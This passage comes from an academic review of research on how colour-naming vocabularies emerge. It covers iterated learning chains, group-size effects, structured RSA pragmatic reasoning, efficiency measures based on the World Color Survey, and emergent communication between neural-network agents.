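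Real languages provide similar evidence. Karjus and colleagues cite a study of about 250 languages, which found that related meanings such as "fire" and "flame" share a word more often than unrelated ones such as "fire" and "salt". Another study found that languages in warm climates are more likely to use one word for ice and snow. The experiments add evidence about the cause, because Karjus and colleagues controlled which meanings people needed to distinguish.

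### Vocabularies that pass from learner to learner

People can also develop orderly categories without communicating. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013), each participant learned a made-up colour vocabulary from examples and then applied it to 330 colours. Some of the resulting labels became the examples for the next participant, forming 30 chains of 13 learners each. Participants had no partner and received no feedback on whether their labels were right.

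Each chain had a limit of two to six colour words. Learners saw six randomly chosen examples of each word, so someone learning three words saw only 18 labelled colours. In 20 chains, the first learner's examples came from a vocabulary that assigned words to colours at random. The other ten chains started with the colours divided by hue or by lightness, so that Xu and colleagues could check whether the starting point still mattered at the end.

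As the random vocabularies passed from learner to learner, they quickly became more regular. They also became more like those in the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named the same 330 colours. Languages with three colour words, for example, usually have one for light colours, one for dark colours and one for reddish colours.

Like Brochhagen and colleagues, Xu and colleagues separate selection for successful communication from the systematic errors that learners make. Their experiment leaves out selection. The shares of different languages then typically approach a fixed balance that depends only on learners' errors. Suppose there are two vocabularies, one with compact categories and one with scattered categories. If learners turn the compact one into the scattered one 10 per cent of the time and do the reverse 40 per cent of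 the time, the balance is reached when

0.1 · (share of compact) = 0.4 · (share of scattered)

The compact vocabulary then has a share of 80 per cent, whatever the starting point and even if it is no better for communication. Griffiths and Kalish had already proved that if learners use Bayes' rule and choose each language in proportion to their belief in it, the final shares equal the learners' prior probabilities. A chain of such learners therefore shows what they expected before they saw any examples.

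In the colour experiment, the bias probably comes from generalisation. A learner with 18 examples has to name more than 300 other colours, and the natural choice is the word for a similar colour. This breaks up scattered categories, since an isolated colour keeps its unusual label only if it is among the examples and the next learner doesn't treat it as an exception. O'Connor's learners generalise in the same way, but unlike the people in this experiment, they also need successful communication to strengthen a signal.

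Real colour vocabularies have compact categories, as the equilibrium theory predicts, but learning alone would also produce them, so their compactness is weaker evidence for the theory. Communication may still matter outside the laboratory. In similar chains with no imposed limit and no need to be understood, a vocabulary could lose useful distinctions because simpler vocabularies are easier to learn. Xu and colleagues fixed the maximum number of words, so their experiment cannot explain why some languages have three basic colour words and others have eleven.

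The participants also came from a university community in California and already knew English colour words. Xu and colleagues told them they were learning a new language and allowed at most six words, so they could not simply copy the eleven basic colour terms of English. English may still have influenced where they drew some of the borders.

### Why large groups arrive at similar categories

Even if people form categories by similarity, separate groups could divide the same things differently, because many Voronoi languages can be equally good and the one a group adopts may depend on chance. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, tested whether group size affects how much separate groups' categories differ. In their online "Grouping Game", people sorted a continuous range of ambiguous images, alone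 or with others.

Category systems varied widely from one individual to another and from one small group to another. Large populations consistently produced similar systems, even though they had different members and no contact with each other.

Guilbeault and colleagues explain the result by critical mass, the point at which enough people use a category for the rest to adopt it. One person's unusual category can reach that point by luck in a small group, but in a large group it needs many independent supporters. The categories that spread in large groups are therefore those that many people are inclined to use anyway.

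A simpler calculation shows how group size can magnify a weak preference. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one way of dividing the images, 40 per cent prefer another, and each group adopts the choice of most of its members. Two people would agree 52 per cent of the time, two groups of five 57 per cent, and two groups of 51 about 86 per cent. People in the experiment didn't vote, but communication can have a similar effect if common preferences are more likely to spread.

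As in the colour chains, the categories reflect tendencies that people bring with them. But here the tendencies were too weak or too varied to make individuals agree, and communication in a large population made the common ones prevail. People may need less communication to agree on colour categories because most of them perceive similarities between colours in much the same way.

The result also means that when two unrelated communities divide colours or shapes in the same way, other divisions might have worked too, and most individuals might not have chosen that one on their own. Large communities could repeatedly arrive at one of several good systems because slightly more people favour it at the start. Small communities would more often keep whichever system they happened to adopt first.

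## What happens when pragmatic reasoning takes similarity into account?

People with too few words usually let similar things share one. A standard RSA speaker has no reason to do this, because the speaker's utility depends only on the listener's chance of picking exactly the right meaning. If the speaker means light blue, a listener who pictures dark blue is just as wrong as one who pictures red. Carlsson and Dubhashi developed structured RSA (sRSA) to give the speaker partial credit when the listener picks a similar meaning. They then tested whether reasoning this way makes colour vocabularies more efficient, first with the words of real languages and then with words that emerged among neural networks.

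### Partial credit for near misses

In standard RSA, if all words take equal effort, the utility of word w for meaning m is log L(m|w). In sRSA it is

U(w, m) = log Σ Z(m, m′) · L(m′|w)

The sum covers every meaning m′ that the listener might choose, and multiplies the probability of each by its similarity to m. It therefore gives the average similarity between what the speaker means and what the listener picks. Carlsson and Dubhashi adapted the formula from Tom Leinster, who extended entropy and related measures to sets of things that resemble one another. The speaker chooses words in proportion to the average similarity raised to the power α:

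S(w|m) ∝ [Σ Z(m, m′) · L(m′|w)]^α

The listener's rule stays the same. If no two meanings are at all alike, Z is the identity matrix, so only L(m|w) remains in the sum and sRSA becomes standard RSA.

Suppose a speaker with α = 5 wants to convey light blue. After hearing word A, the listener assigns a probability of 0.5 to light blue and 0.5 to dark blue. After hearing word B, the listener assigns 0.6 to light blue and 0.4 to red. Light blue has a similarity of 0.8 to dark blue and 0.1 to red.

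| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the listener picks light blue | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average similarity to light blue | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64 |
| Probability that a standard RSA speaker chooses the word | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Probability that an sRSA speaker chooses the word | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Over several rounds, the two kinds of reasoning can lead to different vocabularies. Suppose there are only two words for the three colours. The fit values for light blue, dark blue and red are 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30 for word *a*, and 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70 for word *b*. The colours are equally likely, and dark blue also has a similarity of 0.1 to red. The table shows how often the speaker says *a* for each colour.

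| | Light blue | Dark blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RSA, one round | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Standard RSA, two rounds | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| sRSA, one round | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| sRSA, two rounds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The lexicon slightly favours *b* for dark blue. Standard RSA amplifies this preference, so dark blue ends up sharing a word with red. For an sRSA speaker, *a* is the better word for dark blue even at the start, because a listener who hears it will probably think of one of the two blues.

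Similarity alone still can't create a convention. If every word fits every meaning equally well, an sRSA speaker chooses a word at random, just as a standard RSA speaker does.

### Losing useful distinctions

Partial credit can also make speakers give up distinctions that would cost nothing to keep. Suppose there are two equally likely colours with similarity z, and two words, so that each colour could have its own. In standard RSA, a slight bias in the lexicon grows from round to round if α is greater than 1. In sRSA, each round multiplies the log-odds of a slight bias by

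α · (1 − z) / (1 + z)

The bias therefore grows only if α is greater than (1 + z) / (1 − z). This threshold is 1.2 for colours with a similarity of 0.1, 3 for a similarity of 0.5 and 9 for a similarity of 0.8.

Below the threshold, even a strong bias fades. Suppose two blues have a similarity of 0.8, and each word fits its own blue with a value of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. At α = 5, the speaker uses the expected word 71 per cent of the time after one round, 61 per cent after two and 56 per cent after three. The two words become interchangeable, although distinct uses would have let the listener identify the exact shade. With Carlsson and Dubhashi's similarity formula for colours, this happens at α = 5 to any two colours less than about 20 CIELAB units apart. The thresholds would differ with more colours and words.

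Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that no round of standard RSA can lower the quantity G, but their proof doesn't apply to sRSA. The sRSA listener follows Bayes' rule, which is no longer the best response to the speaker when interpretations similar to the intended meaning earn credit.

### Measuring a colour vocabulary

Testing whether sRSA improves a vocabulary requires data on how people name colours and a way to score the result. The data come from the World Color Survey. Kay and Cook explain in *World Color Survey* that the survey began in 1976 to test an earlier study by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, who had compared the colour words of 20 languages. Critics had objected that Berlin and Kay interviewed very few speakers of each language, that all the speakers also knew English, and that the interviews took place around San Francisco.

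The new survey covered 110 unwritten languages from 45 families. Fieldworkers showed the 330 colour chips one at a time, in a fixed random order, to an average of 24 speakers of each language and asked them for a short name for each chip. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral shades from white to black.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, score such vocabularies on how much information the words carry. They assume that a speaker who looks at a chip doesn't perceive its colour exactly. The speaker's meaning M is a set of probabilities over possible colours, highest at the chip's true colour and falling along a bell curve with CIELAB distance. W is the word, and U is the colour itself. Two quantities describe a vocabulary:

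- **Complexity**, I(M;W), is the number of bits that the word carries about the speaker's meaning.
- **Accuracy**, I(W;U), is the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the colour.

Both are mutual information. For complexity, the formula is

I(M;W) = Σ P(m) · S(w|m) · log₂[S(w|m) / P(w)]

where P(w) is how often the speaker uses word w overall.

The two can differ. Suppose there are four equally likely colours, two blues and two reds. Someone who sees one of the blues gives it a probability of 0.7 and the other blue 0.3, and the same goes for the reds.

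| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One word for both blues, one for both reds | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two words, each for one blue and one red | 1 bit | 0.12 bits |
| A word for each colour | 2 bits | 1.12 bits |

The second and third vocabularies are equally complex, but the second is much more accurate. Separate words for all four colours add another bit of complexity but only 0.12 bits of accuracy, because speakers can't reliably tell the two blues or the two reds apart. They would be an improvement only if a bit of accuracy mattered more than eight times as much as a bit of simplicity.

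The efficiency frontier is the highest accuracy that any vocabulary can reach at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found it by looking for the vocabularies that minimise

I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

for many values of β, which sets how much accuracy matters. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the similarity formula.) Real languages turned out to lie close to the frontier, with an average shortfall of 0.18 bits. To check that this wasn't true of any reasonable vocabulary, the researchers made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the hues of the chart. For 93 per cent of languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than all 39 variants.

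The most efficient vocabularies on this measure have blurred borders. Lipman showed that vague words never help players who care only about the payoff, but this measure also penalises complexity. A speaker who sometimes says "blue" and sometimes "green" for a colour near the border lowers the complexity while losing little accuracy.

Carlsson and Dubhashi also use an older score called well-formedness, which Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal introduced in 2007. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) gives the exact definition. Each pair of chips that share a word adds its similarity to the score, and each pair with different words adds 1 minus its similarity. The score is high when categories contain similar colours and differ clearly from one another.

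If two blues have a similarity of 0.80 and each has a similarity of 0.002 to a red, a vocabulary with one word for both blues and another for red has a well-formedness of 0.80 + 0.998 + 0.998, or about 2.80. Grouping one of the blues with red instead scores only 1.20. Giving each colour its own word scores 2.20, so splitting a category can lower well-formedness, although it never lowers accuracy.

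Regier, Kay and Khetarpal found that the partitions with the highest well-formedness closely resemble real vocabularies with three to six colour words. Jraissati and Douven tried eleven categories, the number of basic colour terms in English and French. The best partition they found has no category for red but has separate categories for cyan and dark turquoise, which French speakers count as green or blue. So a partition with more categories can have high well-formedness without closely matching how people name colours.

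### Reasoning with the words of 110 languages

In their study of real languages, Carlsson and Dubhashi asked what would happen if speakers reasoned about a listener before naming a colour. They began with a speaker who used each word for a chip as often as people in the survey had, excluding any word that wasn't the most common name for at least ten chips. The listener interpreted these words by Bayes' rule. Carlsson and Dubhashi then applied standard RSA or sRSA with α = 5. The speaker could mean any of the 330 chips, all equally likely, so a few words couldn't identify most of them exactly.

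Both kinds of reasoning made the vocabularies more complex and more accurate, probably because people in the survey often disagreed about a chip's name, while a speaker with α = 5 uses the best word much more consistently. Standard RSA brought the vocabularies no closer to the frontier after one round and seemed to move them away in the limit of infinitely many rounds. With sRSA, the vocabularies were very close to the frontier after one round and remained so in the limit. Both kinds of reasoning also improved well-formedness after one round, but sRSA improved it more, and its vocabularies reached the best possible scores in the limit.

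A calculation helps to explain why standard RSA does badly here. If the listener follows Bayes' rule and words cost nothing, the speaker's expected utility is

E[log₂ L(m|w)] = I(M;W) − H(M)

H(M) is the entropy of the meanings, which doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Raising the utility of a standard RSA speaker therefore means raising complexity, which the objective that defines the frontier penalizes. Accuracy may not rise with it. In the example with two blues and two reds, a standard RSA speaker gets the same utility from the compact two-word vocabulary as from the scattered one, because each leaves the listener with two possibilities, while an sRSA speaker gets more utility from the compact one.

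Carlsson and Dubhashi also show the difference in a game with six colours, using a lexicon based on the Culina language. In the limit, a light blue and a green end up with the same word in standard RSA. With sRSA, the listener can identify three of the colours exactly, and the other three, all blues, share a word.

The most striking case is Karajá, a language of Brazil, whose colour vocabulary was an outlier on both efficiency and well-formedness. A few rounds of sRSA made it nearly optimal on both, while standard RSA seemed to move it further from the frontier. One round of sRSA produced smooth regions on a map of the most likely word for each colour chip, whereas the regions stayed ragged under standard RSA, even in the limit.

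Carlsson and Dubhashi find it intriguing that sRSA needs only one or two rounds, since people rarely seem to reason more deeply than that. However, most of the languages started close to the frontier. When Zaslavsky and colleagues treated all colours as equally likely, real vocabularies were on average only 0.24 bits short of it. Karajá is more informative because it started further away. But if sRSA can make even an inefficient vocabulary efficient, its success with the other languages does little to explain why their vocabularies are already efficient.

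The survey's answers may also not be a suitable starting point. RSA starts from literal agents, who don't reason about the other person, but people who name a colour for a fieldworker may already be thinking about how they will be understood. The survey had no listener who had to pick a chip from the chart, so we can't tell from it whether Karajá speakers would change their words in the way sRSA predicts.

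### Learning words from scratch

In their other study, Carlsson and Dubhashi replaced the survey's words with a lexicon that agents had to learn. This combines the three processes in the earlier models: trial and error, reasoning about a partner, and similarity between meanings. Each of two agents had its own small neural network with one hidden layer of 25 units. The network took a colour's CIELAB coordinates and returned a number from 0 to 1 for how well each word fitted it. A game had five steps:

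1. Chance decided which agent would be the speaker and which the listener.
2. Both saw the same five colours from the chart, and the speaker learned which one was the target.
3. Each agent used its own network as the lexicon and carried out several rounds of RSA or sRSA, with α = 5.
4. The speaker chose a word at random according to the resulting probabilities, and the listener chose a colour in the same way.
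5. Both agents received 1 if the listener had chosen the target and 0 otherwise. Each then adjusted its network to make its choice more likely if it had earned a reward.

Carlsson and Dubhashi varied the recursion depth from 0 to 5 and trained each kind of agent 100 times from different random starting points. Each run had 10,000 updates, with 100 games per update. They compared these agents with plain reinforcement learners, whose networks chose words and colours without pragmatic reasoning. They measured how efficiently the agents named all the colours in the chart.

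At a recursion depth of 2, the sRSA agents came closest to the frontier. The plain learners also came close. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had reported the same of similar agents in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*. Standard RSA agents did worst, so pragmatic reasoning without similarity was worse than no pragmatic reasoning.

The networks of all three kinds of agent could represent that similar colours suit similar words. Carlsson and Dubhashi conclude that the sRSA agents' efficiency comes from using similarity in the reasoning itself, and that a graded lexicon isn't enough to explain it. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning matters during training or during the test. The agents trained with five colours in view and were tested with all 330. Because the sRSA agents used similarity both times,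 they may have learned a better lexicon, or they may have used an ordinary lexicon better during the test. Training agents with standard RSA and testing them with sRSA could show which.

The result is more surprising because a listener who chose a similar colour during training earned nothing, as in Lewis's game. The sRSA speakers still reasoned as if near misses had some value. Only five colours were drawn from the whole chart, so the target would often have had no close neighbour among them, and this mistake may have done little harm.

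### Why the lexicons became ambiguous

As recursion depth increased, the sRSA agents' use of words became more complex and accurate, but their underlying lexicons became less so. Carlsson and Dubhashi measured the lexicons by what a speaker would say after only one step of reasoning. They describe the lexicons' growing ambiguity as a tool for efficient communication and compare it to Peloquin and colleagues' finding that efficient lexicons often contain ambiguous words.

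A simpler explanation may be that agents who reason more can succeed with a less precise lexicon, because reasoning can amplify a weak preference. For two words and two meanings with no similarity, the table shows how well each word must fit its own meaning for the listener to be right 99 per cent of the time at α = 5. Each word's fit with the other meaning is 1 minus this value.

| Rounds of reasoning | Fit needed |
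|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.51 |

Once agents nearly always succeed, their rewards give them little reason to make the lexicon more precise. On this explanation, pragmatic reasoning compensates for the ambiguity, which needn't bring any benefit of its own. This ambiguity differs from that of "bat", which has two clear meanings, because a word that fits one colour at 0.55 and another at 0.45 hardly has a literal meaning at all. It also doesn't let speakers reuse easy words, as ambiguity does in the model by Peloquin and colleagues, because all the words in Carlsson and Dubhashi's game are equally easy to use.

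The lexicons of standard RSA agents also became more ambiguous with depth, but the complexity and accuracy of what the agents said fell after a few rounds. A more ambiguous lexicon therefore doesn't guarantee better communication.

### How far the scores favour sRSA

The similarity matrix in sRSA uses the same formula as the well-formedness score. An sRSA speaker tries to make the listener's guess similar to the target by this measure, and vocabularies score higher when they group colours by the same measure. Carlsson and Dubhashi say that the match between sRSA and the best possible map for Karajá is perhaps to be expected. The improvement in well-formedness shows that the model works as intended, but it is weak evidence about language.

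The efficiency frontier is a more independent test, but not a fully independent one, because accuracy also depends on bell curves over CIELAB distance. These curves are much narrower than the similarity function. For two colours 20 units apart, similarity is 0.67, but the bell curve centred on one has fallen below 0.05 of its peak at the other. An sRSA speaker is therefore rewarded substantially for confusions that the accuracy measure treats as serious. Coming close to the frontier despite this mismatch is a meaningful result, but any procedure that produces compact categories in CIELAB space would probably do well too. Real languages and plain reinforcement learners also come close.

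All the results assume that the 330 colours are equally likely. Zaslavsky and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they used the survey to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. With these estimates, the average difference between the most efficient vocabularies and real ones fell from 0.39 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), by the same group, also argues that need matters, alongside perception. Both the listener's rule in sRSA and the frontier can take unequal probabilities into account, but Carlsson and Dubhashi left this for later work.

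The value of α matters more in sRSA than in standard RSA, because similar colours lose their separate words if α is too low. Carlsson and Dubhashi report results only for α = 5, well above the 0.9 and 1.2 that best fitted people's choices in the game with the faces. In the two-colour calculation, colours with any similarity would not keep separate words in the long run at α = 1. Estimates from other games and models may not apply here, but it would be useful to know whether sRSA still approaches the frontier when α is close to 1.

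The model gives both agents the same similarity matrix, but people differ in how they see colours and in how much a given mistake matters to them. Such differences could make communication much less successful. In the earlier example with three colours and two words, suppose the speaker uses standard RSA and the listener uses sRSA, each for two rounds. The speaker usually says b for dark blue, but the listener takes b to mean red. They succeed with dark blue only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two sRSA agents. This is an extreme case, since one agent ignores similarity completely. Carlsson and Dubhashi suggest that future research study agents with different notions of similarity.

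### When people have to tell similar colours apart

Neither study predicts what a person would say or understand. In *Colors in Context*, Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) tested a pragmatic model of colour words on human data, but their model rewards the speaker only when the listener picks the exact target. They paired people online to play a reference game in which the speaker described the target, one of three colour patches, in a chat box. The researchers kept 948 games with nearly 47,000 rounds. The three colours were all clearly different in the "far" condition and all similar in the "close" condition. In the "split" condition, one of the other patches was similar to the target.

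| | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who chose correctly | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| Average words per message | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Messages with a comparative, such as "darker" | 1.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Messages with a superlative, such as "brightest" | 2.2% | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Similarity affects the model only through the lexicon. A neural network converts the description into a bell curve over colours, so similar colours fit the description about equally well. Standard RSA then works out which colour a speaker would have described that way. Some newer models have the same structure. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), for instance, the literal meaning of a message is its similarity to each image, but the speaker tries to make the listener choose the exact image.

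Pragmatic reasoning helps listeners distinguish similar colours. In one case, the patches were an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a purplish brown, and a person had described the ordinary blue as "blue". The literal listener gave the cyan a probability of 91 per cent. But a speaker who meant the cyan could have used many good descriptions, such as "bright blue", while hardly any description led this listener to the ordinary blue. The pragmatic listener therefore raised the probability of the ordinary blue to 68 per cent.

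Overall, the gains were small. On one set of games, pragmatic reasoning raised accuracy from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. A combination of several models reached 87.0 per cent on the final test set, compared with 85.1 for the literal listener and 91.1 for people. Most of the improvement came in the split and close conditions.

These are also the conditions in which sRSA, with the similarity matrix that Carlsson and Dubhashi use, would probably describe people badly. Suppose that "blue" leaves the listener undecided between the target and a similar blue, while "darker blue" gives the target a probability of 0.9. The two blues have a similarity of 0.8, α is 5 and both descriptions take equal effort. A standard RSA speaker says "darker blue" 95 per cent of the time. An sRSA speaker says it only 60 per cent of the time, because sRSA treats choosing the similar blue as a partial success, so "blue" scores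 almost as well. People in the split condition instead made more effort to single out the target, writing longer messages and using comparatives about eight times as often as in the far condition.

The people in Monroe and colleagues' game had good reason to be precise, since only the exact patch was correct. The similarity matrix should therefore depend on how much a mistake matters in the task, as well as on how alike the colours look. In this game it should be close to the identity matrix, for which sRSA is the same as standard RSA. Someone choosing paint for a wall might accept a slightly different blue, so a matrix based on perception could be appropriate. Carlsson and Dubhashi don't offer a way to work out the matrix from the task.

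No later work seems to test sRSA on people's choices or apply it beyond colour. The next steps Carlsson and Dubhashi list in slides about their paper are the colour game by Monroe and colleagues, uncertainty about similarity, and other kinds of meaning. Standard RSA has had more scrutiny. For example, *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, by Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, checks how much RSA's reasoning adds to a simpler baseline when predicting what listeners do.

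*The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023) reports an experiment that matches sRSA more closely. In 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers, one person named 30 colour samples as in an ordinary naming study, and the other guessed which sample each name referred to. The English speakers then played again, trying to communicate exactly which sample they meant. Ordinary naming corresponds to the starting point in Carlsson and Dubhashi's study of real languages, and deliberate communication to the speaker who reasons about a listener. If sRSA is right, people should change their words in the second game so that wrong guesses are closer to the intended colour, even when the exact sample remains hard to identify.

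## Which vocabularies emerge among neural networks and simulated populations?

In Carlsson and Dubhashi's colour game, plain reinforcement learners came close to the efficiency frontier without reasoning about each other, so an efficient colour vocabulary doesn't require explicit pragmatic reasoning. Researchers in emergent communication, the study of signals that neural networks develop while learning a shared task, have tried many other rewards, contexts and populations. They have found that an efficient vocabulary can look unlike any human one, and that agents who understand each other almost perfectly may not share a vocabulary.

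### Efficient vocabularies that no language has

In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), Kågebäck and colleagues trained two networks to play a signalling game that rewards near misses. The speaker sees a colour and chooses a word, and the listener picks a colour from the chart. Both receive a reward equal to the similarity between the two colours, calculated with the same formula Carlsson and Dubhashi use. Similarity is part of the payoff in this game, whereas in sRSA it is part of the speaker's reasoning.

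Chaabouni and colleagues instead rewarded networks for picking the right colour from a set of candidates. The networks' vocabularies also came close to the frontier, but only when each message was a separate symbol. When the networks could send continuous signals, their systems became more complex and eventually less efficient.

Even the efficient vocabularies did not always resemble human ones. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found the same mismatch in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, where they generated 800 artificial vocabularies of three to ten words by choosing a prototype for each word at random. In these vocabularies, speakers use a word more often the closer a colour is to its prototype. All 800 were close to the frontier and tended to be closer than the real languages in the World Color Survey, but 38 per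 cent were unlike any language in the survey.

Closeness to the frontier is therefore a weak test of a model of colour naming, because random prototypes pass it, although some tidy vocabularies fail. Carlsson and colleagues also divided the colour chart by hue alone, so that each category included both the lightest and darkest shades. These categories were highly convex and easy for a network to learn, but they weren't especially efficient, because a word that covers both pale pink and dark red leaves the listener with a wide range of colours to choose from.

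### Learning and communicating in turn

Xu and colleagues had found that colour vocabularies become more like human ones as they pass from learner to learner, a process called iterated learning. Carlsson and colleagues combined it with communication. Each generation has a new speaker and a new listener, which go through four steps:

1. The speaker learns from 300 examples of colours that the previous speaker named. Some colours come up more than once, so a new speaker sees at most about 200 of the 330 colours on average.
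2. The listener learns to understand this speaker by playing Kågebäck's game, while the speaker's network stays fixed.
3. Both play the game and adjust their networks to earn more.
4. The speaker names 300 colours for the next generation to learn from.

The first speaker learns from random names, and the process runs for up to 250 generations. To see which part mattered, the researchers also ran it without communication and with only one generation.

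| Procedure | Resulting vocabularies |
|---|---|
| Learning and communication | Efficient, and about as complex as real languages |
| Learning only | Fairly efficient but often too simple; about 6 per cent had one word for every colour |
| Communication only | Informative, but often more complex than any language in the survey |

With both pressures, vocabularies stayed within the human range of complexity even when speakers had 100 words available. A new speaker can easily lose a distinction that appears in only a few examples, while playing the game restores distinctions that help the listener.

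The combined process also favoured human-like vocabularies over other efficient ones. Carlsson and colleagues started it with the 302 artificial vocabularies that were unlike any real language. The average difference from the nearest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale that Zaslavsky and colleagues use. Efficiency also improved slightly, although it was already close to its maximum.

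For vocabularies with three words, the most efficient one in theory differs from those that people use. Most runs with three words ended near the human pattern, and a minority ended near the theoretical optimum. Human languages may therefore have settled on a slightly less efficient solution that is easier to reach. However, about 7 per cent of the vocabularies with four words had separate words for green and blue but no clear word for dark colours, a combination absent from the survey.

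These agents used no pragmatic reasoning and never saw a context. Their success shows that a community could develop an efficient, human-like colour vocabulary without either, as long as guesses close to the right colour earn partial rewards. It doesn't show that real communities did so. Carlsson and colleagues also say they don't know which details of the procedure are essential.

### Reconstructing a meaning or picking it out

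Kågebäck's listener has to produce a colour close to the speaker's, while Chaabouni's has to recognise the right one among candidates. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, prove that the two tasks can favour very different codes. They call the tasks reconstruction and discrimination. If S(x) is the message for input x, and R is the receiver's response, the players try to minimise one of two losses:

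- **Reconstruction:** ‖R(S(x)) − x‖², the squared distance between the receiver's guess and the input.
- **Discrimination:** −log P(the receiver picks x), where the other candidates are inputs drawn at random.

They then ask whether inputs that share a message resemble each other. A code is semantically consistent if

E[‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂)] < E[‖x₁ − x₂‖²]

Two inputs with the same message must be closer together, on average, than two inputs drawn at random. Equivalently, inputs must vary less within a message than they do overall.

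In reconstruction, the receiver's best guess for a message is the mean of the inputs that share it. The average loss is then

Σ P(m) · Var(X | m)

where P(m) is how often the sender uses message m and Var(X | m) is the variance of the inputs that receive it. The best Voronoi language with squared loss minimises the same quantity. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent, if the receiver can make any guess and at least one consistent code is available to the sender.

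In discrimination, only the sizes of the groups matter. Suppose there is one wrong candidate. If it would have received a different message, the receiver can rule it out. If it would have received the same message, the receiver has to guess. The chance of success is therefore

1 − ½ · Σ P(m)²

This is highest when the sender uses all messages equally often, regardless of which inputs share a message. The game with four equally likely points on a line and two signals shows the difference.

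| Grouping | Average squared error in reconstruction | Success in discrimination | Semantically consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.25 | 75% | Yes |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 0.50 | 69% | Yes |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1.00 | 75% | Yes |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 1.25 | 75% | No |

The last grouping is useless for reconstruction but works as well as any other for discrimination. The third grouping is also scattered but passes the test for semantic consistency, so semantic consistency is a much weaker requirement than convexity.

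These results assume that the wrong candidates are random. If they are always similar to the target, discrimination can favour scattered groups. For example, if the two candidates are always neighbours on the line, the grouping {1, 3} and {2, 4} succeeds every time, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} succeeds only two-thirds of the time. Similarly, when near-synonyms often appeared together in the experiment by Karjus and colleagues, participants gave them different words.

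Ben Zion and colleagues tested the theory with networks that sent messages of four symbols about pictures of coloured shapes or handwritten digits. They compared the variation among images that shared a message with the variation expected if the images were shuffled between messages. They also tested how often agents could pick out an image from 41 candidates.

| Images and training task | Reduction in variation within messages | Success at picking the image |
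|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 48% | 32% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 18% | 62% |
| Digits, reconstruction | 64% | 88% |
| Digits, discrimination | 31% | 79% |

Reconstruction led agents to group similar images more strongly, as the theory predicts. With the shapes, the agents that were better at picking out images had the less orderly code, so success at the task is weak evidence of whether messages have coherent meanings. In an earlier experiment that Ben Zion and colleagues cite, agents that had learned to tell images apart could also tell apart patches of random noise, which suggests that their signals did not describe anything a person would recognise.

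Discrimination still produced more order than shuffling would, although the theory doesn't require it to. All the senders used an image-processing network already trained to reconstruct images, which may have made them treat similar images alike. The researchers also used this network to measure variation, which may favour the agents trained on reconstruction.

Ben Zion and colleagues define a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which also requires inputs with similar messages to resemble each other. They prove that reconstruction leads to it if the receiver is accurate enough and similar messages lead to similar guesses. Their experiments didn't settle whether reconstruction has this effect in practice. When they grouped messages made of the same pair of symbols, variation within the groups was only 3 to 9 per cent lower than after shuffling, and neither task did better on both sets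 of images.

### Balancing success, information and simplicity

Agents can also train on both tasks at once. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, trained networks to maximise

λ_U · utility − λ_I · reconstruction error − λ_C · complexity

Utility is success at the task, such as telling a target colour from another colour. The reconstruction error is low if the listener can tell what the speaker saw without knowing the task. Complexity has the same meaning as in the efficiency frontier. The three weights, written λ, set how much each term matters.

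The researchers gradually increased the penalty for complexity in a colour game. The agents used fewer and fewer words, merging yellow with orange, for example. Their vocabularies stayed near the frontier throughout and resembled different human languages at different stages. Staying near the frontier is less surprising here than in the experiment by Carlsson and colleagues, because the training objective already penalises complexity and rewards information about the colour.

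Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, applied the same approach to 25,000 photographs. The speaker and listener saw two objects from the same photograph, such as two baseball players, and the speaker had to indicate one with a single signal. The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights. They then had the speakers name objects without seeing an alternative and compared these names with those that English speakers had given, again measuring the difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

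| What the agents optimised | Success in context | Difference from English naming | Difference from English in number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 95% | 0.84 | 559 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 |
| Simplicity only | 58% | 0.99 | 381 |
| Best match to English | 72% | 0.55 | 22 |

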